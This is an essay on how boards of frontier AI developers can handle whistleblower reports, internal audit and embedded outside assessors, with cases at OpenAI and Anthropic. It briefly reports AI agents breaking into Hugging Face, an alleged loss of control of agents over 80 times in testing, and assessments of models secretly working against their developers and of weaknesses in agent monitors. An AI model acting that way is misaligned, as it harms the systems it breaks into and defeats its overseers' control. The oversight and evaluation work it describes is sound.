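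Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that internal audit could be the contact point for whistleblowers. Because internal audit reports directly to the board, this would remove several points where managers can intercept a report. But Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal audit, and many developers may not have such a unit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. The scores cover only the published frameworks, so some of the seven developers may have internal auditors that their frameworks don't mention.

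No matter where reports are sent, the board should have its own access to the full log, with every report numbered in order. The board can then see which reports managers reclassified, merged or closed, and ask for the originals.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific law on whistleblowing at AI developers. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

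Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must tell an employee who made a report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

What the engineer can report depends heavily on the wording of her company's safety framework. Six hours without a monitor may not be a danger on the scale the law describes, but SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company promises continuous monitoring in its framework, she can report a breach of the law. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally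 unclear. They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. An employee will struggle to show that the company broke a promise worded like that. Directors should consider this when they approve a framework, because vague commitments also reduce the number of whistleblower reports they receive.

The law has other gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and happens to see something alarming might not. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists, outside evaluators or external ethics boards as protected recipients.

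The quarterly deadline is also too slow for a release decision. If the engineer files her report the day after a quarterly update, the directors may not see it for three months, and the model could be on sale by then. When a report concerns a model close to release, a board should ask to see it within a day or two.

At OpenAI, these updates must go to the directors of the company that develops the models. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, is not one of them, but he should probably get the updates because OpenAI must pass on to him whatever it regularly shares with those directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no right to the updates under SB 53, because its trustees are not directors.

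The European Union's rules are softer on safety culture and firmer on deadlines. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports, not retaliating against people who take information about severe risks to the authorities, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. Because these are examples, a company could leave one out and still keep its promise.

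The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive binds companies through each member state's own law, and the AI Act extends it to reports of AI Act breaches. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the whistleblower feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, but the directive does not require anyone to tell the directors about the report.

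The United States still had no federal AI safety law in September 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does require the board's audit committee at a company listed on a US stock exchange to set up procedures for employees to submit concerns about accounting anonymously. Alphabet's directors must therefore give employees a way to report concerns about Google's accounts, but no federal law requires them to do the same for concerns about a dangerous model.

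### Who receives reports at three developers

Anthropic's published rules give the board the clearest role. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to escalate reports about that officer to the directors. It has since committed to giving the directors quarterly updates on reported breaches, which they now receive. One weakness is that the same officer carries out the policy and receives reports that it isn't working. An employee might reasonably see a complaint about a missed safety test as a complaint about that officer, so directors should check who decides which reports go straight to the board.

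OpenAI has published a *Raising Concerns Policy*, and said in 2024 that it also had an anonymous hotline. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its protocol for severe risks, refers employees who suspect a breach to that policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports, but the passage does not name the SSC or the directors as recipients. A committee with the power to halt a release should not have to wait for the quarterly update that SB 53 requires, and could ask OpenAI to copy it on every report about a model.

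Google's code of conduct directs employees to report misconduct to a manager, the personnel department or the company's ethics and compliance staff, who run a helpline. These channels handle every kind of misconduct, from bribery to harassment, so the person who receives a report may not understand why a change to a test threshold matters. Google DeepMind's directors and safety council could solve much of this problem by naming a technically trained person to read any report that mentions a model.

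*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose governance details about the models they use internally, including incident reporting and response channels. Disclosing the number of reports each year and the share that reached directors would be even more useful, because a well-written policy is little evidence that anyone uses it.

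### Are whistleblower reports too negative?

Schuett and colleagues suggested that whistleblower reports might be too negative. Evidence from other industries gives only limited support to this claim if it means that individual reports are usually false or exaggerated.

NAVEX runs reporting systems for thousands of organisations and publishes an annual benchmark of how reports are resolved. Its 2025 edition found that the median organisation substantiated 46% of reports in 2024. Unsubstantiated reports may still be true, because the investigator may have found too little evidence either way. Who investigates also matters, because a company may be reluctant to find against its own managers.

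NAVEX's benchmarks have regularly shown a higher substantiation rate for named reports than for anonymous ones. This may be because investigators can phone a named employee with questions, while most anonymous reporters never check back for them. Anonymity may also attract careless or malicious reports. A board that sees a low substantiation rate for anonymous reports should find out how many of them the company closed because it couldn't reach the reporter.

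These figures mostly come from ordinary workplace complaints, and nobody has published a comparable rate for reports about AI safety. If the 46% rate did apply, a board that received three unrelated reports of serious problems and dismissed each one as more likely wrong than right would have an 84% chance of dismissing at least one correct report (1 − 0.54³).

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports at over 900 listed US companies. The more employees used the internal system, the fewer and smaller the fines and lawsuits their company later faced. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that a company one standard deviation above average in its use of the system, which would put it ahead of roughly five companies in six, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and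 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

The reports may have let managers fix problems before they became lawsuits. Well-run companies may also encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations. Either way, a board should not treat a rise in reports as a sign that the company is getting worse, or reward managers for reducing the number.

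Whistleblower reports can all be accurate and still give a board too bleak a picture. Suppose a company runs 100 tests on a model, 10 fail, and employees accurately report four of the failures. A board that relied on those reports would have too negative a picture, because it wouldn't hear about the 90 tests that passed. It would also be unaware of six failures, so in that respect its picture would be too positive. Boards should use whistleblower reports to find problems, and get the overall pass rate from the test records.

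### Separating tone from accuracy

People who have tried for months to get a manager's attention are often angry by the time they write to a board. Their anger can make an accurate report sound exaggerated. A calm, well-organised report can also be wrong. Board members can avoid being swayed by tone if they split a report into separate claims before judging any of them.

The engineer might have written: "Management is reckless. They turned off the monitor on run 14 for six hours to save money, and nobody on the team thinks this model is safe." The table treats each claim separately.

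| Claim | Kind of claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone switched off the monitor for six hours | Event | The monitor's log |
| They did it to save money | Motive | The written approval, if there is one, and an interview with whoever gave it |
| Nobody on the team thinks the model is safe | Opinion of a group | Interviews with team members chosen at random |
| Management is reckless | Judgement | The board's own view, once it has checked the rest |

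If the log shows that the monitor was off for six hours, the report was useful, even if two colleagues think the model is safe and a software fault caused the outage. An investigator who closes the case as "unsubstantiated" because the report was wrong about the motive would hide the most important fact, which is that the monitor was off. The board should ask for a finding on each claim instead of one verdict on the whole report.

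The board should also assess the facts separately from the whistleblower's motive. An employee who has just missed a promotion may have a grudge, but that doesn't change the six hours recorded in the monitor's log.

### Reports that nobody makes

Employees who say nothing may be a larger problem for boards. Some fear losing money. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the terms.

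That defence matters less than it might appear, because departing employees had to decide what to sign without knowing that the company would never carry out the threat. A board could have found the clause by reading the standard exit agreement, which is probably only a few pages long. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. Directors of other developers could ask for the same terms.

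Confidentiality agreements can also discourage staff from speaking to the board, even when nobody intends this. Nearly everything a safety researcher learns at work is confidential, and an employee may not be sure whether a trustee or a board member of a separate nonprofit counts as an outsider. Any written assurance that staff may speak to the board should therefore name each oversight body it covers.

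Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows why this needs to be explicit. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said the company had earlier formally warned him for sharing a memo about its weak security with board members. He said OpenAI gave a leak as its reason for dismissing him, and that the leak in question was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. Colleagues who heard both accounts could still have concluded that writing to a director was risky.

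Board members can watch for drops in the number of reports, which may mean employees are afraid to report. If a company usually receives 12 reports a month and gets 4, chance alone would produce a month that low less than 1% of the time, assuming the reports are unrelated. The board should then ask what happened that month. Managers may have fixed a common problem, or they may have dismissed someone and made others afraid to speak up.

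### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and was examining the incident from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

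A week later the three sent their own account to the SSC and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to the press about a less monitorable type of model and say they believe they stayed within their job mandates. They say the company was still developing the rules for the investigation at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

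OpenAI told Wang that it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said the dismissals of the three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader endorsed the three employees' recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

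The public cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not given specific reasons, and Korbak says he got his only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals because of privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, so OpenAI's public silence is weak evidence against it. The SSC should not accept the same silence, because much of the dispute concerns things that leave dated records:

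- The information policies in force on the day of each alleged violation, and any changes since.
- Korbak's messages to METR, which METR should also have.
- Wang's requests to the IT department, and her message to the executive.
- The investigator's notes, and any record of the three exit meetings.
- A list of other employees whom OpenAI investigated for mishandling information in the past two years, and what happened to them.

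The list of other employees would help most in judging the charge that the company used the violations as a pretext. If OpenAI usually gives a warning for similar conduct but dismissed these three, it should explain why it treated them differently. If it has also dismissed salespeople and engineers for the same thing, the charge looks much weaker. Some board members may be able to check Balesni's account from their own knowledge, since he says he was coordinating with board members. Those members should tell their colleagues what they knew and let someone else lead the review.

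Even if the three broke a rule, their dismissal may have frightened others. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues are no longer inside the company and have a stake in that conclusion, but the board can investigate it without deciding whether the dismissals were fair. It could compare the number of internal reports before and after October 1, and ask safety staff whether they now know what they may share with an evaluator. If many of them don't, OpenAI should clarify its rules, regardless of who was right about the dismissals.

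SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who shares information with METR, an outside evaluator, because the law covers reports to managers and the authorities. An employee whose job includes talking to outside evaluators therefore needs written permission that sets out what they can share.

### Two resignations and an anonymous warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first and largest stage of training models. In a public post, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he also gave up his equity to leave. People rarely give up shares for a claim they don't believe, so the board can be fairly confident that Coxon was sincere, but giving up his equity is not evidence that he was right.

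In this case, however, the managers disputed little. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to a personal blog post (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Anthropic nevertheless continued to develop its models.

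The directors therefore had little reason to investigate whether Coxon had told the truth. His central complaint was a judgement about strategy, and his work gave him no special knowledge of how the company weighs risks. Hubinger's remark should have concerned them more, because it came from the person whose job is closest to the problem. They could have asked what the plan needs to cover, who is writing it, and what the company will not do until it exists. They should also compare their last risk report with Hubinger's public remark, which they can do without a whistleblower. If the report described the lack of a plan less plainly, it was too positive.

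David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). "Broken" is too vague to check, but few people are better placed than Robinson to know which warnings were dropped between a safety report's first and last drafts. An SSC member could ask him which report he was least comfortable with, and then compare its drafts.

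A board could offer all departing safety staff a private interview with a board member. It would be better to hold the interview before they leave, because afterward they may not have to answer. Robinson, for example, no longer does.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

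If a journalist reports that many employees are worried, the board should take the report seriously without assuming that it describes the whole staff. "Many" could mean 30 people or 3,000, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Unlike the reporter, the board can survey everybody. Employees may not answer honestly if they fear that managers will trace their answers, but an old technique called randomised response reduces this problem. Each person privately flips a coin before answering the question "Do you think our strongest model is too dangerous to release?" Those who get heads answer yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes reflects that person's opinion.

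The board can still estimate the overall share. If 60% of people answer yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads. The remaining 10 points come from the half of the staff who got tails, so about 20% of employees think the model is too dangerous. The method needs a large group because the coin flips add noise. Even with 400 answers, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower than the estimate.

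A survey measures only how worried people are, and the board also needs to know whether their worries are justified. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the complaint, and the number of incidents doesn't measure how serious they were. But OpenAI's directors can get the full list and compare it with the log of staff reports. If employees reported 60 of the incidents and the SSC heard about five, reports aren't reaching the committee. If employees reported only five, the SSC should find out whether they missed the rest, thought they didn't matter or were afraid to report them.

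## Using internal audit and outside assessors

A board doesn't have time to investigate every serious concern itself, but it can hand much of the checking to internal auditors and outside assessors, the two sources that Schuett and colleagues expect to be the most objective. Their objectivity depends heavily on who chooses them, who pays them and who sees their findings first.

### The three lines of defence

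Many companies, especially banks, divide risk management among three groups, known as lines of defence. The first line consists of the teams whose work creates the risk and who are responsible for controlling it. At an AI developer, these teams train models and build products. The second line, which would usually include safety and compliance staff, advises those teams and challenges their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether the other two do what they say, and reports to the directors, typically through their audit committee.

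A board learns different things from the second and third lines. The head of risk might report that a new model is unlikely to help an attacker. The head of internal audit would report how far the directors can trust that conclusion, and might warn them that the method for evaluating risks is flawed (an example from Schuett).

One person's job can span two lines. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved training and release decisions and also oversaw the safety policy, belonged to the first line or the second. Board members can ask whether a person would have to criticise their own earlier decision to give the board bad news, which an internal auditor should never have to do.

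### An audit of one safety promise

Suppose a developer promises that "every model is tested before internal use". The safety team reports that, over the past six months, the developer kept this promise for all 68 models on the team's register. The directors ask internal audit to check.

The auditor first needs a list of every model the promise covers, which auditors call the population. The auditor takes this list from the records of the computers that run the models, because the safety team's register may leave out models that nobody tested. The computer records show that staff used 80 models, so 12 are missing from the register. The auditor also has to establish what counts as a model. For example, the company's policy should make clear whether engineers must test a model again after retraining it for a day.

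The auditor then examines all 12 missing models, because they are the most likely to be untested, and a random sample of 25 of the other 68.

For each model, the auditor compares the time of first use with the time testing finished, and checks that staff used the version that was tested. An engineer's assurance that "we always test first" is much weaker evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that an auditor who sees only policies and written procedures can judge whether a safeguard is well designed, but also needs interviews, incident records and technical logs to find out whether it works. The credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited a known vulnerability that it had left unpatched.

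The evidence might look like this:

| | Missing from the register | On the register |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 12 | 25 |
| Tested before anyone used them | 0 | 21 |
| Tested only after staff had started using them | 0 | 3 |
| Only an earlier version tested | 9 | 1 |
| Never tested | 3 | 0 |

Four of the 25 models on the register (16%) broke the promise, which suggests that about 11 of the 68 did. With a sample this small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 5 to 22. The directors don't need a more exact figure, because even 5 would show that the safety team's report was wrong.

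The auditor then writes up the finding in the format that Gomez and colleagues suggest, with a risk rating, a description of the problem and its impact, a recommendation, the managers' response and the name of the person who will fix the problem. In this example, the auditor has found that the company's computers will run any model, tested or not, so keeping the promise has depended on busy engineers remembering it. The auditor recommends that the system block any model without a valid test record, and managers agree to make the change by March 31.

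In April the auditor follows up by trying to run an untested model and drawing a new sample, because a manager's note that the problem is "closed" would not be enough. The directors should also see a list of overdue findings with their original deadlines at every meeting. Otherwise, managers can postpone a fix several times without anyone noticing.

This audit would establish that tests took place, but a developer could pass it by running a ten-minute test that no model ever fails. Judging the tests themselves requires specialists, who are scarce, and Gomez and colleagues expect the conclusions to go out of date sooner, as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Their illustrative audit plan allows 100 days for auditing tests of hacking ability and 80 days for auditing incident response. A small team could finish only a few such audits a year, so the directors need to decide which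 promises matter most.

### Schuett's case and the objections to it

Schuett argues for internal audit largely because of the incentives staff face. The people who test a model during development are often the people who built it. They want to release it and may unknowingly play down a worrying result. Developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude they are good enough. An internal auditor could sit in on the discussion of the results, ask why the team skipped a test that other developers run, and compare the company's safety framework with what staff actually do.

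Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the reason may be that well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors. Schuett leaves open whether internal auditors would have made any difference in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. An auditor could have told the directors which models had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, but would have been much less likely to resolve whether Altman was misleading his colleagues.

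One objection is that hardly anyone is an expert in both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. That seems a more practical way to start, because a company can hire one experienced auditor much faster than it can train a team.

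Late findings are harder to avoid. Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so three models could be released between one audit and the next. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases, and gives the board less certainty. Internal audit is therefore a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe to launch next week. It is better suited to checking processes that stay the same from one model to the next. If a company ran an untested model on its computers in January, it will probably run another in June, so a finding in March is still useful.

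Auditors may also grow close to the colleagues they examine. The board can reduce this problem by appointing the head of audit, setting that person's pay and meeting them regularly without managers present. Staff who move to internal audit from a safety team should not audit safeguards they recently helped design. Auditors who own shares in the company also have a financial interest in its launches, so the board should consider paying them entirely in cash.

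Schuett also expects friction, since audits take up researchers' time and can delay a release by weeks or months. For a safety committee, that friction is partly the purpose. But teams that find audits pointless will cooperate as little as they can, which is another reason to audit only a few important subjects.

### What developers have promised about audits

Stelling and colleagues rated twelve published safety frameworks and scored internal and outside audit separately. The table covers the companies that build the best-known models and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that scored unusually well.

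| Developer | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Stelling and colleagues scored Microsoft highest on internal audit because its framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit", although it was unclear whether those auditors look at AI risks or only at whether staff followed procedure. Anthropic's framework promised an outside review about once a year, but explicitly limited it to procedure. An assessor could therefore have confirmed that the company wrote a required report without checking whether the report was right. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its framework.

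Meta scored 0% on internal audit, but as a large listed company it almost certainly has a team that checks its financial controls. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, will also need people to test its financial controls. Directors of such companies may therefore be able to have an existing team check safety promises too, which is easier than creating a new team. But they should not assume that anyone has audited a model just because the company has an internal audit team.

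All twelve developers also scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A board that receives an outside report should therefore ask whether managers had any part in editing it.

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Signatories can have internal auditors or someone else do the checking. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks.

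### From remote tests to a desk in the office

Most outside assessors have worked remotely. The developer gives them access to a model shortly before its release, and they send it questions and tasks. OpenAI argues that outside assessors give it extra protection "against self-confirmation". But remote assessors can't see whether the developer's own monitors work, or what staff do with a model before release.

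Even an outside review of internal matters can depend on what the company says. When the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, according to Gomez and colleagues. METR followed good practice by rating where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Still, because a manager's claim doesn't become independent evidence when an assessor repeats it, board members reading any outside review should find out which facts the assessor saw first-hand.

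In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access to some of its systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one at a leading AI developer in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

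In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators see what employees in similar roles see, and that the company refuse further requests only for a specific reason. They also recommend that the evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

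### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
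| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest training run of one kind | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
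| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report; full findings to the SSC |

Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and many records from earlier tests. But they see only "select" evaluations, and if they ask for more, OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

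Employees are harder for Apollo to reach. It can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about a suppressed test result would therefore know that OpenAI would hear about the approach. Few would take that risk so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information.

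Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for part of a training run. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's log. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to attest to it. OpenAI can decline, and Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

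This rule is reasonable because a careless remark should not become a published finding. Sutskever's memo showed how easily second-hand claims spread. But the rule also gives the company control over facts that only its employees know, such as why someone overrode a warning. A board member who reads in Apollo's report that OpenAI declined an attestation should ask both Apollo and OpenAI what the attestation concerned.

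The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, subject to similar requests, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The gap between the pledge and the pilot

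These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce, one of the assessors, has said so, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much narrower terms, and the title of its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the result as a step towards embedded evaluation.

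Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She compared their position to that of an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Her strongest point is about conversations, because staff can tell an assessor things the assessor did not ask about. An assessor who sees only approved documents and people gets filtered information, just as the board does.

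OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. There are also legitimate reasons for caution, because an outsider reading all of Slack would see personal messages, customers' secrets and perhaps details that would help a thief steal a model.

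Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. This seems right. The assessors get four months with unreleased models, far more than outside testers usually get, and their freedom to describe their own limits makes the reports much easier to interpret. But the pilot should not reassure a board about anything outside its scope. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests detect deception well, the SSC will not have learned whether staff ran those tests on every model.

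Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access. SSC members could ask now for a list of everything the assessors requested and did not get, and use it to set the terms for that assessment. Anthropic's directors should likewise compare the company's arrangements with its pledge, since "ongoing" specifies only how long evaluators stay, not what they can see.

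### Who reads the findings first

Even an independent and thorough assessor can do little for a board if the findings reach only managers. Transluce's terms are good in this respect because the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models that the public will never see. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the SSC. If that fails, Transluce can raise its concerns with the SSC directly.

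For internal models, the SSC's members may be the only people outside management who read what Transluce found. They can't rely on journalists or other researchers to notice a problem they miss, so somebody on the committee or working for it needs to understand the full version of the findings.

Goodfire's position is different because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very valuable, but the SSC should treat Goodfire's findings as technical help for the first line unless it also gets them directly. The SSC should also make sure that Apollo and METR can send it their full findings, including what they heard from employees and could not publish.

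When assessors report their findings matters as much as who receives them. In September, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is no reason to delay telling the board. A director who hears of a serious weakness only after managers have fixed it can't ask whether the company should have stopped using the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response to findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a body such as the SSC. The board should define "serious" itself, and ask assessors to notify it and management on the same day.

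### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether outside auditors are objective comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

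Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old rules. For plants in the new system, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
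- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports. The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

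Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, so it is unlikely that the old system had simply attracted dishonest auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

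The experiment seriously undermines any general claim that auditors are the most objective source. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were legally separate from the plants and had technical training, but they were still wrong about roughly half of the plants. A regulator would have been better informed if it had ignored them and assumed that most plants broke the rules.

### How far Gujarat applies to AI

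OpenAI chose its assessors, as firms did under the old system in Gujarat. It can also approve or reject the individual staff Transluce sends, although Transluce says the grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

An assessor can depend on a company without being paid by it. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and office space. But Transluce hopes to build a larger programme of embedded assessments, and for that it needs developers to keep letting it in. An assessor that published a harsh report might not be invited again. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a board should still want to know about the talks.

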